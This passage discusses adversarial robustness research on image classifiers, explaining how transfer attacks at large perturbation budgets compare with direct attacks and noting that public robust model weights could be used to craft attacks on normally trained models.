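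The attacks used a limit of 16/255, eight times the limit in training, so the 13.2% figure was measured far outside the range the models were trained to resist. The robust versions were also weak by current standards, with between 5.5% and 19.0% accuracy under direct PGD-20 attacks at 4/255. Within 4/255, transfer is a smaller concern for a well-tested robust model, because AutoAttack already uses the model's own weights to search for the most harmful changes, and an attack built on another model will rarely do better. Liu and colleagues also found that robust models withstood transferred attacks much better than normal models did, and that the models most robust to direct attacks generally did best.

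The risk is greater for other people's models. In Awad and colleagues' experiments, attacks generated from robust models also harmed normally trained models more than attacks from other normally trained models did, and most classifiers in use are normally trained. They did not test any web-scale robust model as a source of attacks, but anyone can download AdvXL's weights and use them to generate attacks.
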